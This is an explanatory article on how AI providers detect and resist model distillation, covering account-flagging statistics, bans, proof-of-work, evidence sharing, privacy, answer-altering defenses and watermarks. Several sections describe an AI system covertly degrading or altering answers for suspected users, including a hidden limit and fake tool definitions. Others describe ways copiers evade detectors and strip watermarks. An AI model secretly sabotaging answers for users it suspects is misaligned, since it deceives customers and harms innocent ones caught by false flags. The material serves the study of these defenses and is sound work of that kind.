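More than half of the flagged requests are innocent. If the million requests contained 10,000 extraction attempts, the same detector would flag 9,000 of them and 990 honest requests, so about 90% of its flags would be right. Its flags are therefore more reliable in groups of customers where distillers make up a larger share. According to Anthropic, new API accounts are such a group.

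The provider can do much better by counting flags for each account before it bans anyone. Suppose the original million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and ten of these accounts make all 1,000 extraction attempts. Each distiller's account will collect about 90 flags. An honest account will collect 0.1 on average, and the chance that it gets five or more is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.001)^k(0.999)^{100-k}\approx 7\times10^{-8}.$$

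In a batch of 9,990 honest accounts and ten distillers, a rule that bans any account with five flags would almost certainly catch all ten distillers. It would ban an honest customer less than once in a thousand such batches.

The formula assumes that the detector's errors are independent, so that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely for the same customer. This is often untrue. A teacher whose software asks Claude to explain its thinking inside tags might trigger the classifier with every request. If ten honest accounts triggered it this way and the detector made no other mistakes, the overall false-positive rate would still be 0.1%, but the rule would ban all ten along with the ten distillers.

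Distillers can also exploit the rule by spreading their requests across many accounts. If 1,000 accounts each sent one extraction attempt among 99 ordinary requests, each account would typically get only one flag.

| Situation | Distillers' accounts banned | Innocent accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 of 10 | Almost certainly none |
| Errors concentrated in ten honest accounts | 10 of 10 | 10 |
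| One extraction attempt per account | Almost certainly none of 1,000 | Almost certainly none |

To catch the 1,000 spread-out accounts, the provider would have to count flags across the whole network, which requires knowing that the accounts are linked. A person should look at what the flagged requests have in common before the provider bans an account, to protect customers like the teacher.

### Graduated limits and bans

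Providers can restrict an account without banning it. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic puts stricter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, and may then ban them. Wang and colleagues argue that a milder penalty lets a provider use a more sensitive detector, because a false alarm does less harm to an innocent customer. They were writing about a defense that adds noise to the model's scores, but the same argument supports temporary limits.

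A customer can contest a limit only if the provider discloses it. Anthropic faced this problem with a related safeguard in June 2026. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company's documentation said Claude would recognize requests for help developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible, though Willison would prefer that it drop them altogether. Hidden limits are harder for distillers to work around, but an honest researcher might waste weeks on bad results without knowing the cause.

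Bans work best when they come early. At 860 requests a day per account, a distiller needs about 5,900 accounts to collect Alibaba's 151 million exchanges if each account lasts a month. If each account is banned after two hours, it collects only about 72 exchanges, and the distiller needs about 2.1 million accounts. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began. A distiller could send requests faster before the ban, but sudden heavy use of a new account is a warning sign.

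Banning part of a network has less effect than banning all of it. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that distillers' software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Investigators might do better to wait until they have identified the whole network, but the distiller keeps collecting answers in the meantime.

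### Making extraction more expensive

Proof-of-work can make distillation more expensive without the provider having to prove that anyone is a distiller. The provider sends a puzzle that the customer's computer must solve before it receives the model's answer. In a common version, the computer must find a number that, combined with the provider's message, gives a hash whose first $k$ bits are zero. This takes $2^k$ guesses on average, while the provider can check the solution with one calculation. Twenty zeros take about a million guesses and 27 take about 134 million.

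*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that gives harder proof-of-work puzzles to customers whose queries reveal more about the model. The paper reports that copiers needed up to 100 times more computing, and ordinary users at most twice as much. The method suits free services better than frontier models, whose providers already charge for every token. Raising the price would discourage distillers as much as a puzzle that cost them the same amount to solve, and the provider would receive the money. A distiller who split the work among thousands of accounts might also get the easy puzzles meant for ordinary users.

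Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If one attempt in 500 gets past the classifier, the distiller now pays for 499 failed attempts to obtain one reasoning trace. However, when distillers use stolen cards or API keys, the owners are charged instead. Honest customers also pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. At that false-positive rate, a company that sends 10,000 requests a day could pay for up to ten of these daily.

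The provider loses money too. According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing distillers' business. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $10 million. The actual loss may be smaller, because card companies reverse payments made with stolen cards. Anthropic admits that the incentives favor doing nothing, since defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

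Account checks and higher prices also don't stop a distiller from buying transcripts from resellers. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route harder to block than direct extraction. The provider can act only against the reseller.

### Why companies need to share evidence

Distillers also divide their work among several providers so that no provider sees the whole campaign. Suppose each provider investigates any internet address that connects to ten or more accounts. A distiller could use one address for four accounts at each of three providers. None of them would investigate, but if they combined their records, they would see twelve accounts. A provider that identifies a distiller can also warn the others before the traffic moves to them.

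The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare information. The aggregator knows who its customers are, while the developer can see which requests try to extract reasoning. Cloud platforms can also apply the developer's protections. Anthropic, for example, enforces its preserved-thinking rules for customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

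Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that this exchange was still limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust law allowed them to share. In the same month, the White House promised to give companies information about foreign distillers and help them coordinate. A bill in the House of Representatives would create a voluntary, confidential channel for reporting to the government.

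### Antitrust and liability

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to refuse a particular customer. Just Security argues that sharing narrow technical evidence, such as signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But the companies' lawyers would have to assess each arrangement separately and are likely to be cautious. The safest arrangement is probably for companies to share the evidence but decide independently whether to ban the account.

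The US government faced a similar problem with hacking. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats. The act also protects them from some lawsuits over monitoring and sharing.

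That Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, when Just Security discussed it that spring. Unless Congress has since extended it, the Act protects only what companies shared before it expired.

Even when it is in force, the Act fits distillation poorly. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. A distillation campaign that uses stolen API keys is therefore more likely to qualify than one in which a company pays for its own accounts and trains on the answers. The Act also doesn't permit competitors to organize boycotts or exchange customer lists, and a file of suspected distillers could look like such a list.

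The Law Reform Institute, where the *Just Security* article's author works, has asked the two agencies for a statement on distillation like the 2014 one. The author wants Congress to follow with a permanent exemption. This would remove much of the uncertainty, but distillation raises a competition question that most hacking doesn't, because the companies sharing the evidence sell AI models in competition with the companies they want to exclude. An exemption should therefore cover only technical evidence of covert extraction, so that the leading developers can't use it to shut out a lawful rival.

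Sharing lists of banned customers also makes mistakes more serious. A customer wrongly banned by one provider can usually go to another, but a shared list could lead all of them to refuse. The customer might then sue for defamation or lost business. Each entry should at least come with evidence that other companies can check and a way to withdraw the entry.

### The privacy of audited customers

In query auditing, the provider's software, and sometimes its staff, reads what customers write. The provider also has to keep records, because it cannot detect a pattern over several weeks if it deletes each request at once. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no data. In its September report, Anthropic says that researchers linked to foreign governments abused such agreements, among other methods, to avoid its controls, and argues that identifying misuse requires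 keeping some data.

The same report shows how much Anthropic's investigators can learn about people who have done nothing wrong. In one search, they examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. They also saw the confidential data in the requests that Moonshot had forwarded.

A customer that develops its own AI may compete with the provider. An auditor looking for distillation will examine requests about training models, and could learn what the customer plans to build. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping its auditors separate from its research and sales staff, but customers have to trust that it does so.

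Providers can find many extraction campaigns by having software screen all requests and show investigators only the flagged ones. Payments, addresses and timing often reveal links between accounts, and providers can analyze them without storing the text of requests for long. Companies can also compare such records through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. Exchanging simple hashes of card numbers would be much less safe, because a computer can hash every possible card number and look for matches.

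Identity checks reduce users' privacy, and a provider that collects passports has to protect them from thieves. Some honest people don't have the right documents, and others, such as journalists working under repressive governments, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Requiring documents only for the most capable models or unusually heavy use would spare most of these people, but distillers could still use many small, anonymous accounts on the less capable models.

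## Altering answers so that they train a copy badly

A distiller who gets past the account checks receives the same answers as everyone else. Researchers have therefore tried to change the answers so that a person can still use them but a student model learns little from them or gets worse. These methods badly hurt student models' performance in their inventors' experiments, but three of the four main ones had much less effect when other researchers compared them.

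### The provider's problem

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, write the aim as an optimization problem. In slightly simpler notation, the provider looks for the way $D$ of altering its answers that achieves

$$\max_D\; A_T(D)-\lambda\,A_S\big(\theta^*(D)\big),\qquad \theta^*(D)=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{text}}(\theta;D).$$

Here $A_T$ is the accuracy of the teacher's altered answers, and $A_S$ is the accuracy of a student whose weights $\theta^*$ best fit those answers. The provider chooses $\lambda$ according to how much of the teacher's accuracy it is willing to give up. At $\lambda=0.1$, giving up one point is worthwhile only if the student loses more than ten points.

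The provider doesn't know which student model the copier will train, so most methods use a stand-in called a proxy student. The formula assumes that the copier trains on the answers as received, but a real copier can first clean them up or throw some away, or can train in a different way.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher picks each token. It favors tokens that the teacher considers likely but that would make a student trained on them worse. Testing every possible token by training a student on it would take far too long, so the method uses a shortcut.

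They first calculate the direction $g$ in which changing the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ would most quickly raise its loss on a set of reasoning traces. They then make two copies of the proxy, one shifted slightly in that direction (a little worse at the task) and one shifted the opposite way (a little better). For each possible next token, they compare the two copies' probabilities:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{\ln p(\text{token};\,\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\ln p(\text{token};\,\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}.$$

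If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the better copy does, $\hat\Delta$ is positive, and training on that token would make the proxy worse. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln p_T(\text{token})}{\tau}+\lambda\hat\Delta\right),$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the defense.

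The table applies this rule to the Tanzania example at $\tau=1$, with made-up values of $\lambda\hat\Delta$.

| Token | Original probability | $\lambda\hat\Delta$ | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 95.0% | −1 | 72.7% |
| Dar | 4.7% | +1 | 26.8% |
| purple | 0.2% | 0 | 0.5% |

In this case the change harms the reader as well as the student, because the model now names the former capital more than a quarter of the time. The method works better where several wordings are equally good. If "so" and "therefore" each had a probability of 50%, the same adjustments of −1 and +1 would change them to 12% and 88%, and the answer would be just as useful to the reader.

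Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the student reached 52% after ordinary distillation. At a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4%, the student reached only 40%. Making the teacher's choices more random, with the same loss of teacher accuracy, left the student at about 52%. In a separate comparison, with settings that barely reduced the teacher's accuracy (from 90% to 89%), the student's accuracy fell from 65% to 56%. The defense also roughly doubled the computing needed to produce an answer, because both copies of the proxy must process every token, though a smaller proxy would need less.

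Accuracy scores measure only the final answer, so they miss much of the damage to the reasoning traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a later paper that Savani co-wrote, reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical traces, nonsense tokens and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes "anti-distillation hacking", in which traces mix languages and become incoherent but still end in the right answer. A customer who wanted to follow the reasoning would have little use for such a trace.

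### Retraining the last layer

Li and colleagues' own method, defensive output generation or DOGe, builds the alteration into the teacher's last layer, which turns the hidden vector into logits. They leave the other weights alone and retrain this layer to lower a loss that is, in simplified form,

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}-\lambda\,m_t\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

$L_{\text{answer}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the answers correct. The sum measures how far the teacher's probabilities $p_i$ are from the proxy's probabilities $q_i$. The factor $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for tokens in the final answer. Training therefore pushes the teacher to reason in ways the proxy wouldn't predict.

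This is an indirect way to harm a student. A clear proof may also differ greatly from what a small model would write, which makes it good training material. The method is also sensitive to $\lambda$. At a third of the default value it gave only modest protection, and at about three times the default both teacher and student scored close to zero.

At the default setting, the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the same one Savani and colleagues used, gained 1.5 points on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, and lost 2.4 on ARC, a science test. One-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma students lost 12.9 and 22.7 points on GSM8K, respectively. The Gemma student also lost 39 points on a test of common sense, although the defensive training had used only math problems.

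The baseline for these losses is unclear. Li and colleagues say in one place that the comparison student was trained on the teacher's ordinary answers, and in another that it was not distilled at all. If it was not distilled, the figures show that training on the altered answers left students worse off than no distillation, but they don't measure how much worse the altered answers were for a copier than ordinary ones.

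Customers pay for this defense too. In an example that Li and colleagues count as a success, the trace is coherent but full of expressions of doubt and unnecessary checks. A customer who pays by the token would pay for those checks.

### Rewriting the trace

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues let the teacher reason normally and then have a second model rewrite the trace before the customer sees it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, they searched automatically for the instruction to the rewriter that did most harm to three proxy students. The winner told it to use obscure, formal and densely technical language. (They also used rewriting to plant a watermark.)

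On GSM8K, a Llama-3.2-3B student trained on the rewritten traces scored 8.6%, compared with 57.7% for one trained on the originals, while the teacher's score rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. But the rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion, so the rewriter could correct the teacher's mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. The table shows how the result depends on the sizes of the rewriter and the teacher.

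| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 120 billion | 88.8% → 91.6% | 57.7% → 8.6% |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8% → 89.3% | 57.7% → 23.6% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8% → 88.1% | 57.7% → 30.2% |
| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5% → 93.3% | 54.5% → 19.9% |

Even when the rewriter was the same size as the teacher, the student lost at least 27.5 points, while the teacher lost less than one. Discarding the traces wouldn't help a copier, since a student trained only on final answers scored 5.2%. But the provider has to generate every trace twice, and the customer has to wait for the second version.

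The rewritten traces are also more readable than those from the other two methods. A language model that graded readability from 1 to 5 gave the originals an average of 4.01 and the rewritten ones 3.83, compared with 2.71 for antidistillation sampling and 2.40 for DOGe. But a language model is a poor judge of this defense, because the instruction asked for text that non-specialists would find hard to follow, and they would probably give the rewritten traces lower scores.

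*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a gentler kind of rewriting, which removes the model's remarks to itself and puts each conclusion before the reasoning for it. This preserves the meaning better, but Ma and colleagues consider its effect on students limited. The paper does report tests on students with up to 32 billion parameters, and it points out that the evidence for antidistillation sampling and DOGe came from students with fewer than 4 billion, much smaller than anything a commercial rival would train.

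### Sharing randomness across accounts

Diao and colleagues' method, lossless anti-distillation sampling, controls the random numbers that the model uses to pick tokens, without editing the wording of the answers. The provider sorts queries into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the seed for the random numbers. Two accounts that each send their fifth query in the same group therefore get the same random numbers, while a single account gets new ones for every query.

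Suppose a copier wants to learn how often the teacher answers "Dar" and asks the same question once from each of 1,000 accounts. Normally, about 47 of the answers would be "Dar". With shared randomness, all 1,000 accounts get the same answer, most likely "Dodoma", and the copier learns no more than it would from one account.

Diao and colleagues quantify the harm to the copier in the simplest case, where there are no prompts and every account just asks for another sample. They prove a bound on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data. With $K$ accounts and $T$ samples each, this bound normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$, but with shared randomness it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. For 100 accounts with 100 samples each, shared randomness makes the bound ten times as large.

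They tested the method with prompts, using Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher. The copier sent ten paraphrases of each original question, and paraphrases of the same question shared a seed 70% of the time, to allow for errors in sorting. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows the share of the ordinary improvement the student still achieved.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | Shared randomness | Improvement kept |
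|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (code) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The students kept more than half of the improvement in every case, so the defense slows a copier down but doesn't make distillation pointless. Sending ten versions of every question also favors the defense, because fewer questions would share a seed if the copier varied them more. Diao and colleagues expect the defense to work less well against someone who copies general ability, and they acknowledge that a copier who worked out how the provider groups queries could partly avoid it.

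The method is "lossless" only within a single account. If thirty pupils each open a new account and type the same request for a story idea, they will all get the same idea. Diao and colleagues mention a similar problem for academics who evaluate a model through many accounts, and recommend giving them separate access. The provider must also keep a count of the subjects each customer asks about, which reduces customers' privacy.

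### Comparisons by other researchers

Jiang tested simpler alterations in *DistillGuard*. Paraphrasing didn't weaken the student, which scored 69.4% on competition math after the heaviest paraphrasing and 67.8% with unaltered answers. Deliberately wrong answers harmed customers more than the student. When Jiang replaced 30% of the teacher's answers with plausible mistakes, the student lost about one point in math, while the score of the answers that customers would receive fell from 78.4% to about 60%.

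Of the nine defenses, only removing the reasoning hurt the student much, and it also cut the teacher's own math score from 78.4% to 12.6%. That drop is odd, because deleting the steps after the model has finished shouldn't change its final answer. The procedure may have lost or damaged many of the answers too, which would explain the teacher's drop and part of the student's fall to 31.4%.

Liu and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting in October 2026, using Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B as the student and 1,000 queries. They tried three ways of copying: fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers, doing the same but with many of the questions generated from templates and follow-ups, and training the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six tests.

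| Way of copying | No defense | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning with generated questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Learning preferences | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest loss is 3.5 points, and two of the nine students did slightly better with the defense than without it. This is far below the 49 points that Ma and colleagues measured, but the two experiments differ. Four-fifths of Liu and colleagues' shared pool of questions came from general chatbot conversations, and only one of their six tests was in math. A student may not learn much from 1,000 such answers even without a defense, which would leave little for a defense to take away. Their results are good evidence that the large effects don't occur in every kind of copying, but weaker evidence about a copier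 who collects long math traces.

Further training can also undo a defense. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a small distilled student and reports that the defenses, including antidistillation sampling at three strengths, break easily. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning on reasoning models anyway, so a copier might repair the damage without trying to.

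### What it means to break a defense

Most of the inventors tested their defenses mainly against a passive copier, who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim of success means little unless it specifies how many queries the copier can send, how many different prompts they have, and what the API lets them send and see. They set no limit on the copier's own computing, because the provider has no control over it.

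They then repeated Savani and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K with the same models and 5,231 prompts, at settings where the teacher still got at least 70% right. In the original results, the stronger of these settings left the student scoring lower than it did before distillation, which would make the traces worthless. Simple cleaning of the collected text, without extra queries or knowledge of the defense, brought the student back above that level at every setting. With twice as many queries, the student recovered almost fully at the three weakest settings. With enough queries, it recovered almost fully at every setting when they also used an additional input feature, which some APIs offer and Anthropic has removed from its newer models.

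Libon and colleagues also propose a minimum number of queries for a fair test. A defense that makes the teacher wrong more often forces honest customers to ask again, so a test should allow the copier as many attempts as a customer would need. If each attempt is right 70% of the time, a customer needs $1/0.7\approx1.4$ attempts on average to get a correct answer, so a copier with 5,231 prompts should get about 7,500 queries. With a budget set this way, the student almost fully recovered at the defense's stronger settings as well.

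A test against a passive copier therefore shows the most a defense might achieve. Ma and colleagues tested more thoroughly than most, since they also tried two copiers who adapted, and neither recovered what the rewriting had removed. But their paraphrasing copier used a much weaker tool than the provider's 120-billion-parameter rewriter. A real copier can try several remedies on the same answers and keep whichever works, and the provider can't take back answers it has already sent.

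A defense that only forces the copier to send more queries may still be worth having, because it raises the copier's bill as a higher price per query would. By that standard, antidistillation sampling does poorly at its weaker settings, because the provider roughly doubles its own computing to double the copier's queries. A distiller as large as Alibaba could probably afford twice as many queries.

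### Altering answers in secret

A provider can avoid affecting most honest customers by altering only the answers it sends to suspected distillers. It then has to decide whether to tell the suspected distillers that their answers are altered.

Some alterations are already in use. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code showed that the API silently added fake tool definitions to the model's instructions in some sessions. A student model trained on records of those sessions could learn to rely on tools that don't exist.

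The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about the limit described earlier, which Anthropic first hid and then made visible after protests. Press accounts differed on whether it was aimed at distillation or at other work on competing AI. Anthropic's documentation, as Willison reported it, supports the second reading, because the limit applied to requests for help developing frontier language models. A distiller can collect thousands of math solutions without making such a request, and someone who asks how to train a model faster may not be distilling anything.

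Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This goes further than the limit Anthropic had just made visible, because developers would be changing answers to questions that may be ordinary.

The best argument for secrecy is that distillers react quickly to anything they notice, as Alibaba's operators did when Anthropic closed their first accounts. A distiller who didn't notice any change might keep paying for weeks to collect bad data, and would then have to work out which data was spoiled.

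A distiller can notice altered answers much more easily than an honest customer can. Someone with thousands of accounts can send the same question from several and compare the answers, and can check math and code automatically. A researcher with one account can't make that comparison, and might publish a wrong conclusion about what the model can do.

If a provider silently spoiled every answer that the detector in the earlier example flagged, more than half of the bad answers would go to honest customers because of false alarms. Those customers may use a subtly wrong piece of code, whereas if the provider had openly blocked their requests, they could have complained or gone elsewhere.

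A provider could reduce the harm by announcing that it sometimes alters answers when it suspects distillation, without revealing which ones, so that customers with strange results would know to ask. It could also keep final answers correct and change only the reasoning. Secret alteration is easiest to justify when strong evidence already ties an account to a campaign, but even then the altered answers can reach innocent people. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' questions to Claude, and altered answers would have reached those customers too.

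## Watermarks and fingerprints as proof of copying

A provider that can't stop distillers from collecting its answers can still try to prove afterwards that a rival trained on them. It can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the text its model writes and later look for that pattern in the rival's model. It can also look for a fingerprint, a behavior or property that two models are unlikely to share unless one is a copy of the other. Researchers have used these methods to identify many student models with few false alarms, but most of the students were small, and most of their makers did nothing to hide the copying.

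### The green-list watermark

Much of the later research builds on a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the provider's software takes three steps:

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding token, or the last few, to get a seed for a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
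3. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.

The lists change with the preceding text, so the model doesn't favor the same words everywhere. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and" and the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a 50% probability each. If only "grey" is green and $\delta=2$, its probability rises to $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx 88\%$. But when one word has a 99.99% probability, a bonus of 2 for the alternatives raises their combined probability only from 0.01% to about 0.07%, so predictable text carries very little of the watermark.

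Anyone with the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens. A text of $T$ tokens without the watermark should contain about $\gamma T$ of them. If it contains $G$, the detector calculates

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

For a text of 200 tokens with $\gamma=0.25$ and 80 green tokens, this gives

$$z=\frac{80-50}{\sqrt{200\times0.25\times0.75}}=\frac{30}{6.12}\approx4.9.$$

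Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of $z>4$, which about three in 100,000 texts without the watermark should exceed. If $z$ followed a bell curve exactly, it would reach 4.9 by chance in about one in two million texts. But *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score produces more false positives than its nominal rate. An exact binomial calculation puts the chance of 80 or more green tokens at about one in 450,000. This is still strong evidence, but the chance of a coincidence is more than four times the bell-curve estimate.

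These figures cover only false alarms. *BiMark* (2025), a paper on a later watermark, points out that how often the detector misses a real watermark depends on how predictable the text is.

Claude's watermark is related to this method. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and it doesn't raise the overall probability of any word. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the key and the few preceding words replace the random number that would ordinarily settle a choice between words such as "grey" and "overcast". Someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match those the key would have produced.

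### How a student picks up the watermark

A student learns to imitate the teacher's word choices, including the ones that came from the key. If the teacher wrote "grey" after "cold and" 88% of the time, the student will tend to do the same, though its developer has never seen the key. The student's own text then contains slightly more green tokens than chance would explain. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. With access to a student's weights, they detected it at a p-value below 0.00001 when as little as 5% of the training text had the watermark. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong from an innocent model.)

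Access to the student model's weights makes copying easier to detect because an examiner can feed the model watermarked text and read its probabilities for every next token. An examiner with only API access can use only the text the student generates, and only where it follows the same few words as in the student's training data. This happens fairly often if the watermark depends on one preceding token, but rarely if it depends on three.

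Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), at Meta, found a more sensitive test for examiners without the weights, which they describe in *Watermark Basins*. They noticed that training on watermarked text shifts a student's weights in a direction specific to the key, in addition to the much larger shift that comes from learning the task. They estimate this direction from text alone:

1. The examiner collects the suspect model's answers to 1,900 math questions. The teacher answers 512 other questions under 1,000 different keys, namely the real one and 999 decoys that the provider never used.
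2. For each set of answers, the examiner calculates how the weights of a small "probe" model would have to change to make those answers more likely.
3. The examiner removes the directions of change that 43 unrelated models have in common, since these reflect math and formatting in general.
4. The examiner ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining direction matches the suspect's.

If a model wasn't trained on watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to come first than any decoy, so it comes first by chance one time in 1,000. Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models for each of three versions of the watermark, using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher. The table compares their test with Sander and colleagues' older method of counting favored tokens, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

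| Preceding tokens that set the watermark | Detected by the new test | Detected by counting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

The new test mostly missed student models that had failed to learn the math, and those are of little use to someone copying a model. It also worked with four teacher models and four kinds of watermark, including SynthID. Storing the student's weights in 8 bits hardly affected the test's results.

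But the test needs a lot of watermarked training data. With the three-token version and a false-positive rate of 1%, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples had the watermark, and it caught more than 90% of student models once the share reached 75%. A developer who combines answers from several teacher models could easily keep the share below 75%. The examiner must also guess what kind of questions the student was trained on. In a separate trial on students trained on math, the test caught 83% with questions from the same collection as the training data, 10% with simpler school problems and 4% with programming questions.

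Chang and colleagues then trained some of the students further on text without the watermark. These results are again for the three-token version and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Further training | Detected from text | Detected with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual math | 4% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on school math | 93% | 100% |
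| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning hid the watermark from the text-based test but left it in the weights. Since developers normally fine-tune a model several times before releasing it, a negative result from testing text from the API doesn't rule out copying. The results in the last column are optimistic because that examiner also had the exact text the students had trained on, which a rival would hand over only under a court order.

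A copier who knows about the watermark can try to remove it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a copier could do this either before or after training the student, and that the student could still keep the teacher's abilities. Liu and colleagues found that rewriting the answers to weaken such signals can also make the student less capable, but the copier can measure that loss and decide whether to accept it.

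### Planted answers

The trace-rewriting method described earlier can also leave a more obvious sign in a student. Ma and colleagues have the rewriting model work a statement of the form "trigger = target" into the teacher's reasoning. The provider later asks the suspect model about the trigger and checks for the target. They call this a watermark, though it works like a fingerprint. This version aims to preserve the student's accuracy, unlike their rewriting against distillation.

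In a made-up example, the traces contain the equation "quillon = 47". A student trained on them may answer 47 when asked what a quillon equals, while other models would do so only by chance. If the provider planted five such pairs with two-digit targets, a model guessing at random would get all five right about once in six billion attempts. Ma and colleagues report that a few questions are enough to recognize a student, with essentially no false alarms.

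However, honest customers receive the same strange equations. If one of them posts an equation online, other models can learn it from the web, and it stops being evidence of copying. A copier who finds the equation can delete it from the training data. A public accusation also reveals the trigger used as evidence, so the provider would need a supply of unused triggers.

### Fingerprints in weights and behavior

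A developer can also train a trigger into its own model. A thief who copies the weights copies the trigger too, and the developer can check for it through the thief's API.

If an examiner has both sets of weights, comparing them directly is better. One measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists of numbers and typically only about 0.001 away from 0 for two unrelated lists of a million weights. A value of 0.9 would therefore be overwhelming evidence of a common origin. The examiner first has to match up the neurons, because reordering them changes the list without changing the model's answers. This method can expose stolen weights or an open model that someone fine-tuned and renamed, but not distillation, because the student model started from different weights.

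Investigators can compare models' behavior through the API. DuFFin, one of the methods in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, puts the same diagnostic questions to the suspect model and to unrelated models and measures how often each agrees with the original. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, since any good model should say that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania. But models from two developers may also share mistakes if they were trained on the same web pages.

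Writing style is even weaker evidence of copying. Anthropic observes that AI models in general often seem to use the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and the word "quietly", so neither habit identifies a particular model.

| Evidence | Access to the suspect model | What it can help prove |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited watermark | API, but weights give a better test | Training on the provider's text |
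| Planted trigger | API | Distillation or stolen weights |
| Similar weights | Weights | Stolen or renamed weights |
| Shared answers and mistakes | API | A possible connection |
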